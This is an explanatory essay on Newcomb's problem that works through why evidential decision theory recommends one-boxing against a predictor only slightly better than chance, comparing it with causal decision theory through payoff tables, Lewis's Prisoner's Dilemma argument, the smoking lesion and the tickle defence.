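# Evidential decision theory and the barely-better-than-chance Newcomb predictor

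## Why does evidential decision theory take one box when the predictor is right only 51% of the time?

The physicist William Newcomb devised the thought experiment known as Newcomb's problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. Philosophers use it to test two rival accounts of how an agent should choose under uncertainty, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT), and they still disagree about the answer. In most versions, a predictor with a nearly perfect record has forecast what the agent will do. With the usual sums of money, though, the two theories conflict as soon as the predictor does very slightly better than a coin toss.

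### The boxes and the payoffs

You have two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000 (K). The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 (M) or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and you keep whatever is in the boxes you take. The predictor has already examined you and forecast your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Nothing you do now can change the contents. You know all of this except what the forecast was. You care only about the money, and you value each dollar equally.

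| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor's accuracy, R, is the probability that the forecast is right given the act you choose. To keep the algebra short, we can assume for now, as Neal (2026) does in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, that R is the same for both acts. If R is 0.51, then 51% of people who one-box find the million, and so do 49% of people who two-box, because the predictor wrongly expected them to one-box.

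### Two kinds of expected value

EDT and CDT both recommend the act with the highest expected value. To calculate an act's expected value, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products. The two theories differ in which probabilities they use.

A textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, introduces the difference with the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Whether she ends up passing or failing, she would rather not have studied, so not studying looks better either way. Philosophers call this a dominance argument, and here it is plainly a bad one, because studying makes her more likely to pass. Suppose she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. With the chapter's values for the outcomes (1 for studying and passing, −8 for studying and failing, 5 for passing without studying,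 −2 for failing without studying), studying has an expected value of 0.1 and not studying has an expected value of −0.6.

Dominance arguments work only when the states of the world are independent of the act, either probabilistically or causally. Studying both causes a pass and makes it more probable, so a student who uses dominance to argue against studying is mistaken on either reading. In Newcomb's problem the two readings give different answers, because your choice is correlated with the contents of the opaque box but has no effect on them.

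Under EDT, you choose the act with the highest expected value given that you perform it, weighting each state by its probability conditional on the act. Under CDT, you choose the act whose effects have the highest expected value, ignoring what the act merely indicates. An early formula for CDT appears in *Letter to David Lewis* (Stalnaker 1980), written in 1972. Stalnaker proposed replacing the probability of an outcome given the act with the probability of a conditional, "if I did this, that would happen". In statistical terms, *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) defines EDT by the average utility among agents who in fact perform the act, and CDT by the average utility if an outside intervention set everyone's act.

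### Where 50.05% comes from

Take EDT first. If you one-box, the million is there with probability R. If you two-box, you have the $1,000 for certain, and the million is there only if the predictor got you wrong, which has probability 1 − R. So the two expected values are:

- One box: R × M
- Two boxes: K + (1 − R) × M

One-boxing has the higher value when R × M > K + (1 − R) × M. Collecting the terms in M gives (2R − 1) × M > K, and with a million and a thousand that means R > 0.5005. (Strictly, EDT calls for probabilities given the act together with everything else the agent knows, and this calculation assumes that the extra knowledge leaves R where it was.)

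| Accuracy R | EDT value of one box | EDT value of two boxes | EDT advantage of one box | CDT advantage of one box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 | $0 | −$1,000 |
| 0.51 | $510,000 | $491,000 | $19,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 | $199,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 | $799,000 | −$1,000 |

When the predictor is right 51% of the time, an average of 51 in every hundred one-boxers find the million, compared with 49 in every hundred two-boxers. Evidential decision theory (EDT) counts this correlation in favor of one-boxing, and a difference of two percentage points in the chance of a million dollars is worth $20,000. Two-boxing adds only a sure $1,000, so EDT favors one-boxing by $19,000. Nozick supposed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6, but at that accuracy EDT favors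 one-boxing by nearly $200,000.

The CDT column is constant. Let p be the agent's probability, before acting, that the million is already in the box. Neither act affects the contents, so CDT uses the same p for both. One-boxing is worth p × M and two-boxing is worth p × M + K, so two-boxing is worth exactly K, or $1,000, more whatever p is.

R does affect p, because an agent who expects to two-box will also expect the predictor to have foreseen it. Suppose R is 0.9 and you are 90% sure that you will two-box. Then p is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18, and CDT values one-boxing at $180,000 and two-boxing at $181,000. If you are instead 90% sure that you will one-box, p rises to 0.82 and the values become $820,000 and $821,000. Both values rise by $640,000, so two-boxing is still worth exactly $1,000 more.

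So causal decision theorists can accept the correlation. Stalnaker, whose own first reaction to the puzzle was to take the dominating act, thought that a two-boxer should be willing to bet, once the choice is made, that the million isn't there. At even odds, that bet is good if the predictor's accuracy is 0.9 and barely favorable if it is 0.51. But causal decision theorists deny that the fair odds on such a bet give anyone a reason to choose differently.

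### The stakes set the bar

The condition on accuracy can be rearranged as R > (1 + K/M)/2, so the threshold depends only on the ratio of the two prizes. Doubling both prizes doesn't change it. Reducing the million to $100,000 raises it to 0.505, and Neal notes that it is 0.55 if the large prize is only ten times the small one. With a large prize of $2,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time.

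Sjölander also points out that EDT favors one-boxing with any predictor better than blind guessing, provided the opaque box's possible prize is large enough. At an accuracy of 0.5001, for instance, the prize must be more than $5 million.

EDT can favor taking one box even when the prediction carries very little information about the choice. A perfect forecast of a choice between two equally likely acts carries one bit of information about that choice. At an accuracy of 0.5005, the forecast carries about 0.0000007 bits, and at 0.51 it still carries only about 0.0003. EDT treats this as weak evidence, but the evidence can be decisive because one prize is a thousand times larger than the other.

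The same point holds in a less lopsided example from the *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* chapter, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two partners in crime must each confess or stay silent. If both confess, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight. If you think there is an 80% chance that your partner will choose as you do, as the chapter assumes, your expected sentence is 4 years if you confess and 2.4 if you stay silent, so EDT favors silence. But with these sentences, EDT favors silence only when the chance of a match is above two-thirds. If your partner matched your choice 51% of the time, EDT and CDT would agree that you should confess.

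### When accuracy differs between one-boxers and two-boxers

A real predictor need not be equally good at spotting both choices, so the general calculation uses the probability that the million is there if you one-box and the probability that it is there if you two-box. Call the first minus the second the evidential gap. One-boxing is worth the first probability times M, and two-boxing is worth the second probability times M, plus K. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing exactly when the evidential gap exceeds K/M, which is 0.001 with the standard payoffs. Sjölander derives the same condition. When accuracy is equal for both acts, the gap is 2R − 1, which again gives an accuracy threshold of 0.5005.

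EDT can produce verdicts that look stranger than the one at 51%. Suppose a predictor almost always predicts two-boxing, so it correctly identifies 99% of two-boxers but only 2% of one-boxers. If you one-box, you have a 98% chance of getting nothing. EDT still recommends one-boxing, because the million is there for 2% of one-boxers and 1% of two-boxers, and that gap of 0.01 is ten times what EDT requires. One-boxing has an evidential value of $20,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

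Because EDT's recommendation depends on the gap, a predictor's overall record, the share of all its forecasts that come true, is not enough to determine it. Suppose that 90% of people two-box, and that the predictor forecasts "two boxes" for everyone without examining anybody. It is right 90% of the time, but the opaque box is always empty, whichever act you choose, so the gap is zero. EDT values one-boxing at $0 and two-boxing at $1,000, so it recommends two-boxing, as CDT does. A predictor that is right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers has the same overall record, but EDT then favors one-boxing by $799,000.

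A poor overall record can be just as misleading. In the same population, a predictor that recognizes every one-boxer but only 40% of two-boxers is right 46% of the time, worse than chance. Yet the million is certain to be there if you one-box and only 60% likely if you two-box. The gap between these probabilities is 0.4, so EDT favors one-boxing by $399,000.

According to Neal, Isaac Levi raised this difficulty in 1975. Levi took "highly accurate" to mean a high overall probability of being right, and argued that the problem then has no determinate solution, because EDT needs conditional figures that the description doesn't supply. Neal answers that we should stipulate those figures, since they measure the predictor's skill regardless of how many people choose each way. That seems right as a way to specify the puzzle, but Levi's point still matters, because anyone who hears of a predictor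 with a 90% record has to ask what the record consists of.

The same ambiguity can arise in one person's beliefs. Suppose someone is nearly certain to two-box and believes that the predictor, as a good judge of character, has foreseen this. They will be nearly certain that the prediction is correct. But they may also think that if they did one-box, it would be a fluke that the predictor had missed. They then consider the million improbable on either choice, so their evidential gap is about zero, and under EDT they should take both boxes despite their great confidence in the predictor.

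### Lewis on how reliable the predictor must be

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) wrote that the predictor need not be extremely reliable, and that the two conceptions of rationality conflict even when the agent thinks the predictive process does "little better than chance". He defined reliability as the average of the agent's confidence that the prediction is correct given that they take the thousand and their confidence that it is correct given that they decline it. This avoids relying on the predictor's overall record, which can mislead. The theories disagree if and only if this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If value is proportional to money, the threshold is 0.5005. If extra money matters less to you the more you have, r may be somewhat higher, which would raise the threshold.

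Lewis's condition is the evidential-gap condition in different notation. The predictor that always says "two boxes" is 100% accurate for people who take both boxes and 0% accurate for people who take one. Its average accuracy is 50%, which is rightly just below the threshold. The pessimistic predictor averages 50.5%, which is above it.

The low accuracy threshold matters to Lewis's argument that a Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. In Lewis's version, each prisoner may take a thousand dollars or leave it, and each receives a million if and only if the *other* leaves it. Nobody has to make a prediction, as long as some process outside your control tends to match your choice. Another person in the same predicament is such a process, because they are a rough replica of you. Most people are poor replicas of one another, so hardly any pair of prisoners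 would qualify if the puzzle required 99% accuracy. But it requires only a little over 50%, so a partner who you think is 51% likely to choose as you do is enough. The evidential values are again $510,000 for leaving the thousand and $491,000 for taking it.

Some pairs fall short even of that, because they may be too unlike each other, both may be apt to choose at random, or the thousand may be too large a fraction of the million. Lewis remarked that in those cases you should take the thousand on any conception of rationality. He would have taken it in every other case too, however reliable the process, reasoning that you always end up a thousand dollars better off than if you had declined it.

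## Is it a mistake to give up $1,000 on so weak a signal?

Nozick thought the puzzle needed a predictor who was almost certain to be right. He presumed that everyone would two-box if the predictor were only 60% accurate. That was a guess about what people would do, but it suggests an objection. If no sensible person would give up $1,000 because of a 60% predictor, a theory that implies they should is mistaken, and its advice looks even worse at 51%.

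### What people do

Neal thinks Nozick was mistaken about people and that many would take one box at 0.6. He has no data at that accuracy. The experiment he examines most closely, published by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky in 1992, used a much better predictor. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers in the session. One box held 20 points and the other held either 250 points or nothing. Supposedly, 92% of the people who took only the uncertain box had found the 250 points, compared with 17% of those who took both. Of the participants, 65% took one box.

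In Shafir and Tversky's experiment, the program didn't exist and the stakes were around a dollar. 35% of the participants two-boxed, even though the stated evidential gap was 0.75, more than nine times the 0.08 (20 divided by 250) that EDT requires for one-boxing. At an accuracy of 0.6, the gap would have been 0.2, which is still enough. But Shafir and Tversky gave everyone the same figures, so their result doesn't show how many one-boxers would have switched at a lower accuracy. Neal expects more people to two-box as the stated accuracy falls, and treats this as a question for experiment.

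The 65% figure also doesn't show that people reason as EDT recommends. In the same study, Shafir and Tversky found that some people cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma when they don't know the other player's choice, but defect when they know it, whatever it is. They suspected that one-boxing has the same cause, which they called quasi-magical thinking.

It would take strong risk aversion to explain Nozick's guess, even though one-boxing at 0.6 carries a 40% chance of leaving with nothing. Suppose each doubling of your wealth is worth the same to you, a common way to model risk aversion. If you own $10,000, EDT favors one-boxing at any accuracy above about 50.5%. If you own only $100, the threshold is about 57.5%, so you would still one-box at 0.6.

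### The same reasons apply at every accuracy

Nozick's remark suggests that many people would two-box when the predictor's accuracy is 0.6 but one-box when it is 0.99. Causal decision theorists (causalists) can object that the reason for two-boxing at 0.6 applies equally at 0.99. Presumably, these people take both boxes at 0.6 because the contents can no longer change and the second box adds $1,000.

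Evidential decision theorists can argue that if the person takes one box at 99% accuracy because one-boxers do better on average, by $979,000, the same reason applies at 51%. The advantage shrinks by $20,000 with each percentage point of accuracy lost, but at 51% it is still $19,000. In 2012 the philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price defended one-boxing on the grounds that it has the better average return. They assumed a 95% accurate predictor, and Neal points out that their argument seems to work equally well at 51%.

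Both arguments count against the mixed pattern, but neither is a reason to give up one half of it rather than the other. So the intuition that we should two-box at 0.6 counts against EDT only if it is stronger than the intuition that we should one-box at 0.99, which counts against CDT.

Nozick also thought that certainty matters. He was a two-boxer, but according to Schmidtz and Wright's *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, he found the case for one-boxing compelling if you know that the predictor is never wrong. Ahmed's *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* (2015) argues that it is irrational to think infallibility makes a difference, and that thinking so is a well-documented cognitive illusion. The arithmetic of both theories supports him. Going from 99% to 100% accuracy adds $20,000 to EDT's case for one-boxing, the same as going from 51% to 52%, and doesn't change CDT's case for two-boxing.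 Causalists still recommend two boxes against a perfect predictor, as Weirich (2015) notes in his review of Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*.

Still, an intuition about a perfect correlation may not carry over to a weak one, because the stakes may differ. Betting on the Past, a case in Ahmed's 2014 book, is an example. Alice must choose between two bets on a proposition P. The generous bet wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false, while the stingy bet wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. P is the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take the stingy bet. If she takes the stingy bet, P is true and she gains $1. If she takes the generous bet, P is false and she loses $1. Ahmed thinks she should obviously take the stingy bet, as EDT recommends, although the generous bet pays $9 more whether or not P is true. But if we replaced P with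 a proposition that only tended to match her choice, EDT would favor the stingy bet only if the probability of a match were above 10 in 11, or about 91%. So someone can agree with Ahmed about Alice without considering a case in which EDT acts on a weak signal.

### Giving some weight to each theory

In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Nozick tried to accommodate both intuitions. He denied that anyone should have complete confidence in either theory. Schmidtz and Wright illustrate this by varying the sum in the transparent box. Someone completely confident in the dominance argument would take both boxes for a single extra dollar, while someone who had the same confidence in EDT would leave behind nearly a million. *Evolution in Action*, Reason's review of the book, describes Nozick's view as a mixture of the two theories.

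Let w be the weight on EDT and 1 − w the weight on CDT, leaving out the symbolic value of acts, which Nozick also counted. EDT puts the advantage of one-boxing at (2R − 1) × M − K, and CDT puts it at −K. The weighted advantage is therefore w × (2R − 1) × M − K, and one-boxing wins when

R > 1/2 + K/(2wM).

| Weight on EDT | One-boxing wins above an accuracy of |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50.05% |
| 50% | 50.1% |
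| 10% | 50.5% |
| 1% | 55% |
| 0.5% | 60% |
| 0.2% | 75% |
| 0.1% | never |

The mixture does moderate the choice when the sums are closer together. With a 90% predictor and equal weights, you would give up as much as $400,000 from the transparent box, compared with $800,000 under EDT alone. With the standard sums, though, the mixture hardly differs from EDT. At an accuracy of 0.6, one-boxing comes out $199,000 ahead under EDT and only $1,000 behind under CDT, so even a little weight on EDT makes one-boxing the better choice.

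To two-box at 0.6 and one-box at 0.99, you would need to give EDT a weight between about 0.1% and 0.5%, which is close to having no confidence in it at all. The range also depends on the prizes. If the transparent box held $10,000, the same choices would require a weight between about 1% and 5%, but a larger prize shouldn't make a person ten times as confident in a theory of rationality.

### Weak odds or a missing cause

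Suppose you have a 49% chance of winning a million dollars and can raise it to 51% for $1,000. The extra two percentage points are worth $20,000, so you should pay. CDT also recommends paying, and would for any increase of more than a tenth of a percentage point. If it were a mistake to act on a small difference in probability, this purchase would be a mistake too. So the objection to EDT at 51% must be that one-boxing doesn't cause the increase.

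Nozick's own example, in which the choice has no effect on the outcome, doesn't depend on weak odds either. In Schmidtz and Wright's telling, Joe knows that his father is either Stu or Tom. Stu died of an inheritable disease that is genetically linked to a taste for academic work. Joe would prefer to be an academic, but he reasons that if he became an athlete, he would be less likely to be Stu's son. Nozick called it wild to choose a career on that basis, since Joe can't change who his father is. If that is right, it is right no matter how strongly the taste is linked to the disease.

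But the predictor's weakness can matter if you doubt that your choice has no influence on the contents. Schmidtz and Wright suspect that many people one-box because they don't quite believe the story. A million dollars is a lot to stake on the claim that your choice has no influence, especially if the predictor also works as a stage magician. Let c be your probability that your choice really does affect the contents, to the full extent of the correlation. CDT then favors one-boxing when c × (2R − 1) × M > K, which is the condition for the weighted theory with c in place of w. The threshold for c is about 0.1% at an accuracy of 0.99, 0.5% at 0.6, and 5% at 0.51.

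So a causalist who puts the chance of trickery at 0.3% should two-box when the predictor is 60% accurate and one-box when it is 99% accurate. This explains Nozick's pattern better than a tiny weight on EDT does, because a 0.3% chance of being tricked is an ordinary belief. The suspicion should also grow with the predictor's success. A 99% record is hard to explain, whereas Neal argues that a moderately accurate predictor could work from ordinary statistics about who chooses what. The weak predictor is therefore the cleaner test of the two theories, since anyone who one-boxes at 51% is probably doing it for the evidentialist's reason.

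### "Why ain'cha rich?" at 51%

The best-known argument for one-boxing is the taunt "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", aimed at two-boxers. *Newcomb University* quotes a 2018 line in which Ahmed compares one-boxing making people rich to water making them wet. The comparison fails with a 51% predictor, since 49% of one-boxers leave with nothing. On average, though, one-boxers still leave with $19,000 more than two-boxers.

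With a predictor that is right 51% of the time, a one-boxer who taunted a two-boxer for being poorer would usually be wrong. If the two are picked at random and their predictions are independent, the one-boxer is richer only when both predictions were right, which has probability R × R. At 51% that is about 26%, so the two-boxer is richer about 74% of the time. The one-boxer is more likely to be richer only when R is above about 0.707. Larger groups don't help much. With 100 people on each side, the one-boxers' average is higher only about 58% of the time, and it takes roughly 3,700 on each side to raise that to 95%.

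This isn't a good objection to EDT, though. Someone who pays $1,000 to raise their chance of getting $1 million from 49% to 51% faces the same odds as a one-boxer. A randomly chosen person who declined the offer will be richer than a randomly chosen buyer 74% of the time, yet everyone agrees that the buyer chose well.

Causalists have another reply, that two-boxers tend to be poorer because they tend to face an empty box and never had a chance at the million. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, traces this reply to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and James Joyce endorsed it in his 1999 book on causal decision theory. Wells compares Newcomb's problem to a game in which the million goes to people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed players happen to take one box and green-eyed players take both, the one-boxers will be richer, but only because of their eyes, and each of them could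 have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes.

The reply works at any accuracy. At 51%, the one-boxers' slightly better opportunities are worth an extra $20,000 on average, and their choice then costs them $1,000, leaving them $19,000 ahead. This accounting is correct, but it would be an exaggeration to say that two-boxers never had a chance, since nearly half of them leave with $1,001,000.

In his 2014 book, Ahmed defends the taunt as a strong argument for one-boxing. He also rejects the complaint that one-boxers could have done better, arguing that a similar complaint about sequences of choices would count against CDT. Weirich answers that an agent directly controls only the present choice, so a causalist can accept the complaint for single choices and reject it for sequences.

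Ahmed (2019) responds directly to Joyce's reply in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*. He imagines that Black has put a chip in Jones's brain. Jones can press button M, which pays nothing, or button O, which pays $1,000. A certain pattern of brain activity always comes before a decision to press M. If the chip detects the pattern, Black arranges for either button to pay an extra million. Jones presses O, the pattern never occurs, and he gets $1,000. Ahmed argues that Jones still had an opportunity to get a million, because he could have pressed M and couldn't have done so without getting the million. The argument relies on a common reading of Harry Frankfurt's stories about free will, on which a hidden controller who is ready to block an outcome deprives the agent of any opportunity to bring it about.

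Black's chip can be a weak predictor by Lewis's measure. The pattern is necessary for pressing M but not sufficient, so it may also occur in people who press O. If it occurs in 98% of them, the chip is right about everyone who presses M and 2% of those who press O, for an average of 51%. EDT again favors M by $19,000. But Ahmed's argument applies only if anyone who presses M is certain to get the million. It doesn't apply if the predictor is right 51% of the time about both kinds of people, because a one-boxer then has a 49% chance of getting nothing.

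Wells also gives cases that count against EDT. In one, you may look inside the opaque box before choosing, or pay a fee to choose without looking. An evidentialist who looks will take both boxes whatever she sees, so her decision to look is evidence that the opaque box is empty. She would pay up to $799,000 not to look if the predictor were 90% accurate, and up to $19,000 if it were 51% accurate. Neal quotes Ahmed's answer to a similar complaint, which is that your choice is evidence of what is in the box only until you learn the contents, so different acts can be rational before and after. That is consistent, but $19,000 is a lot to pay to avoid looking in a box when the predictor is barely better than chance.

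In this example the evidentialists are still richer on average, even after paying, so Wells designed another in which everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin decides whether a box holds a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice, and you may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. A light depends on both the contents and a prediction of your choice, so that once you have seen whether it is on, paying is evidence that the box holds the check. An evidentialist who looked at the light would pay the $3,000, so she instead pays $2,000 not to look and then takes the box for free. She loses $1,000 on average, while a causalist gains $1,000. But at these prices the example works only if the predictor is more than about 97% accurate, assuming it is equally accurate about both choices. At 51% it would work only if the price of the box were below about $50, and the evidentialist would lose less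 than that. A weak predictor could cause large losses this way only if the sums in the box were much larger.

### One prediction for everybody

Neal describes an impersonal Newcomb problem in which the taunt applies to no one. The predictor has estimated what proportion of a population, such as the adults of Toronto, would take one box in this situation, and it makes the same prediction for all of them without examining you. Everyone's opaque box holds the million if most would one-box and is empty if most would two-box. You know how large the majority is but not which choice it favors. With R at 0.51, either 51% or 49% of people would one-box, and you consider the two equally likely.

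If you think of yourself as a typical member of the population, your own choice is a sample of one. The probability that one-boxers are the majority, given that you one-box, is

(0.5 × 0.51) / (0.5 × 0.51 + 0.5 × 0.49) = 0.51.

The probability that the opaque box contains $1,000,000 is 0.51 if you one-box and 0.49 if you two-box. These are the same figures as in the ordinary problem, so EDT again favors one-boxing by $19,000. Yet every two-boxer in the city leaves with exactly $1,000 more than every one-boxer.

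An evidentialist can recover the old average by pooling cities. Across many cities of equal size, half with a one-boxing majority and half with a two-boxing majority, 51% of one-boxers and 49% of two-boxers would have the million. The one-boxers would be richer on average because a slightly larger share of them would live in cities where everybody is rich, but no one-boxer would be richer than a two-boxer in the same city.

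Neal thinks this makes it clear that you should take both boxes. Your choice might match the majority's because of shared genes, a popular book or even the climate, but two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever the cause. He thinks people one-box because there are too many possible causes to picture, and that they would see the point at once if there were only one. Evidentialists can disagree without contradicting themselves, as long as they regard themselves as typical. But they can't support their verdict by pointing to richer neighbors, only by pointing to the average across cities. EDT tells them to maximize that average, and Wells objects that treating the higher average return as the mark of a rational choice begs the question against the causalist.

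## Does the correlation survive what the agent knows about itself?

At an accuracy of 51%, EDT's case for one-boxing rests on a gap of two percentage points between one-boxers' and two-boxers' chances of finding the opaque box full, and that gap has to hold given everything the agent knows. A weak predictor probably works from coarse traits, such as age or education, that people know about themselves. If the agent knows which trait the predictor used and what it forecast for people with that trait, the agent's choice provides no further evidence about the contents of the box, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. Philosophers first developed this argument, called the tickle defence, for a medical case.

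### The smoking lesion

In Ahmed's version of the case, Susan is deciding whether to smoke. She believes that smoking and lung cancer are correlated only because a lesion tends to cause both. Smoking doesn't raise her risk, and she would enjoy it whether or not she has the lesion. Neal knows of nobody who denies that she should smoke. But smokers get cancer more often than non-smokers, so abstaining seems to be the right choice under EDT.

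The philosopher Ellery Eells published a reply in 1981 and developed it in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982). He held that two-boxing is correct and that EDT, properly applied, recommends it too. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) sets out the steps of the argument. The lesion can lead a rational person to smoke only by giving her beliefs and desires that make smoking look best. Susan can tell what she believes and wants before she acts, so she notices her craving (the "tickle"). The craving is evidence that she has the lesion, but once she has noticed it, smoking adds no further evidence. The craving therefore screens off the act from the lesion, and EDT recommends smoking.

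Suppose, for example, that half of all people have the lesion. It gives 90% of them a craving, and 10% of everyone else have the craving too. Of the people with the craving, 80% smoke, and of the people without it, 20% do, regardless of the lesion. Then 74% of smokers have the lesion, compared with 26% of non-smokers. But among people with the craving, 90% of both smokers and non-smokers have the lesion. If Susan has the craving, her probability of having the lesion is 90% whether or not she smokes.

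Eells's 1982 argument assumed that smoking and cancer are independent once we fix whether the lesion is present. *Common causes and decision theory* (1986), which he wrote with Elliott Sober, defends EDT without this assumption and relies instead on claims about rational deliberation.

Ahmed also uses the tickle defence but, as Weirich notes, applies it to realistic cases like Susan's. Eells denies that EDT recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem itself, while Ahmed accepts that it does and defends the recommendation.

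### A predictor that goes by group

Suppose the population consists of two equal groups, and 60% of people one-box in the first and 40% in the second. The predictor forecasts that everyone will choose what most of their group chooses, so everyone in the first group finds the million and nobody in the second does. Since 60% of one-boxers belong to the first group and 60% of two-boxers belong to the second, R is 0.6.

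If you have no idea which group you belong to, EDT values one-boxing at $600,000 and two-boxing at $401,000. If you know your group and the predictor's rule, you know what is in the box, and EDT and CDT both recommend taking the extra $1,000. If you are only fairly sure of your group, your choice is still some evidence of which group you belong to.

| Confidence that you are in the first group | Chance of the million if you one-box | Chance of the million if you two-box | EDT advantage of one box |
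|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 40% | $199,000 |
| 90% | 93.1% | 85.7% | $72,900 |
| 99% | 99.33% | 98.51% | $7,200 |
| 99.9% | 99.93% | 99.85% | −$170 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | −$1,000 |

At 99% confidence the evidential gap is still about 0.008, eight times what EDT requires to one-box. At 99.9% it is about 0.0008, which is slightly too small. EDT switches to two-boxing at about 99.88% confidence, so it one-boxes unless screening off is nearly complete. With these stakes, a small remaining doubt about yourself is enough for EDT to one-box, just as a weak predictor is.

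A weaker predictor is easier to screen off. If 51% of the first group and 49% of the second group one-box, R is 0.51 and EDT switches to two-boxing at a confidence of about 98.7%. So someone who is 99% sure of their group should one-box against the 60% predictor and two-box against the 51% one.

### A predictor that someone could build

Neal describes how a predictor of this kind could work with present-day methods. It sorts people by combinations of ordinary facts, such as whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall, and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimeters. Those four questions give 16 categories. The predictor must then find out how many people in each category one-box. Asking them wouldn't be reliable, because people often act differently when the situation is real. So it tells a sample of people that they face the real problem,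 fakes evidence of its own accuracy, and watches what they do. If it can't predict their choices as well as it claimed, it claims a lower accuracy to a new sample, and repeats this until the claim is true.

A predictor that forecasts each category's majority choice is usually more accurate for one-boxers than for two-boxers, or the reverse. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% one-box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. The predictor correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. It can equalize these rates at about 77% by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and a random 14% of the larger one.

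There is a little evidence that such prediction is possible. After their experiment, Shafir and Tversky found a simple rule that used participants' earlier answers and would have correctly classified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people. Even so, EDT recommends one-boxing at any accuracy above 50.05%.

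Neal considers this a true Newcomb problem only if, given your choice, nothing else you know changes the probability that the forecast is right. The condition holds if you have no evidence about which category you are in, which is plausible if the categories depend on brain volume or gene variants. It can also hold if you know your category but have no reason to treat it differently from the others, for instance because the categories are equally large and you have the same expectations about how people in each would choose. Your choice is then evidence about what people in your category do, much as it is about the majority's choice in the impersonal Newcomb problem.

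The condition fails if you know both your category and what the predictor forecasts for it. Neal discusses a game-show story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She knows nearly all such students two-box, so before choosing she can work out that the opaque box is empty.

Private knowledge can also make the condition fail. You might think of an unusual argument for two-boxing and doubt that a predictor who sorts people into categories would have foreseen it. Neal points out that it is easier to consider yourself an exception when the predictor is wrong about 10% of people than when it is wrong about 0.01%. It is easier still with a 51% predictor, which is wrong about nearly half.

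But your knowledge can change the predictor's accuracy for you without screening off your choice. Neal calculates what people should believe about a 70% accurate predictor under a range of assumptions about the categories. In the case with the smallest gap, someone in the smaller of two categories should think the forecast is 76.9% likely to be right if she one-boxes but only 28.7% if she two-boxes. That badly violates his condition, yet the million is still 76.9% likely if she one-boxes and 71.3% if she two-boxes. This gap of 0.056 is 56 times what EDT requires for one-boxing, so ordinary self-knowledge of this sort would not lead an evidentialist to two-box.

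### Can deliberation remove the rest?

Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT in *The Logic of Decision*, thought that an agent could gain the missing self-knowledge by deliberating. An agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation. Once she knows what these are, he argued, she learns nothing more about the prediction from her act.

Brian Skyrms showed that an evidentialist may never reach that point. In his model, as Huttegger describes it, the agent grows more confident that she will perform whichever act currently has the higher evidential value. As she becomes more certain of what she will do, the gap shrinks between the probability of the million given one-boxing and its probability given two-boxing. If she starts out undecided, the gap is large and she moves toward one-boxing. With the standard prizes, the two acts have equal value when the gap reaches 0.001,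 and she stops there, almost sure that she will one-box.

Huttegger objects that the agent has no reason to stop deliberating while her act is still correlated with the prediction, because she may have more to learn about herself. In his model, the gap between the probability of a one-boxing prediction if she one-boxes and if she two-boxes keeps shrinking, and she ends up certain that she will two-box. The gap need not reach zero, because two-boxing has the higher value once it is below 0.001. It starts at 0.8 with a 90% predictor, but at only 0.02 with a 51% predictor.

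Huttegger accepts that reflection may not get this far if the predictor knows things about how you decide that you can't discover. In his terms, you then don't act with integrity, because your choice depends on something besides your beliefs, your desires and the decision rule you accept.

In 1981 Lewis granted that the tickle defence rules out Newcomb problems for fully rational agents, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he added that partly rational agents also need to know what to do, and they may be unable to tell how strong their desires are until they act. Huttegger replies that we should compare the best versions of the two theories, and that applying CDT is also hard for agents with limited abilities. That is a fair way to compare ideals, but in the two-group example, an agent who is 99% sure of the relevant fact still one-boxes at an accuracy of 0.6, so the defence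 fails even for people with quite good self-knowledge.

Joyce raises a different worry, that an evidentialist who reaches two-boxing may have relied on causal reasoning to get there. Huttegger lists Joyce's 1999 book among the works that criticize the tickle defence. Joyce's later paper, *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), examines ratificationism, another of Jeffrey's attempts at reconciliation. On this view, you should choose an act only if you would still prefer it on the assumption that you had finally decided on it. If you have decided to one-box, the million is probably there, but taking both boxes would still pay $1,000 more, so one-boxing fails the test. Joyce argues that valid arguments of this kind presuppose CDT. The comparison does look causal, since it holds the likely contents of the box fixed while varying the act.

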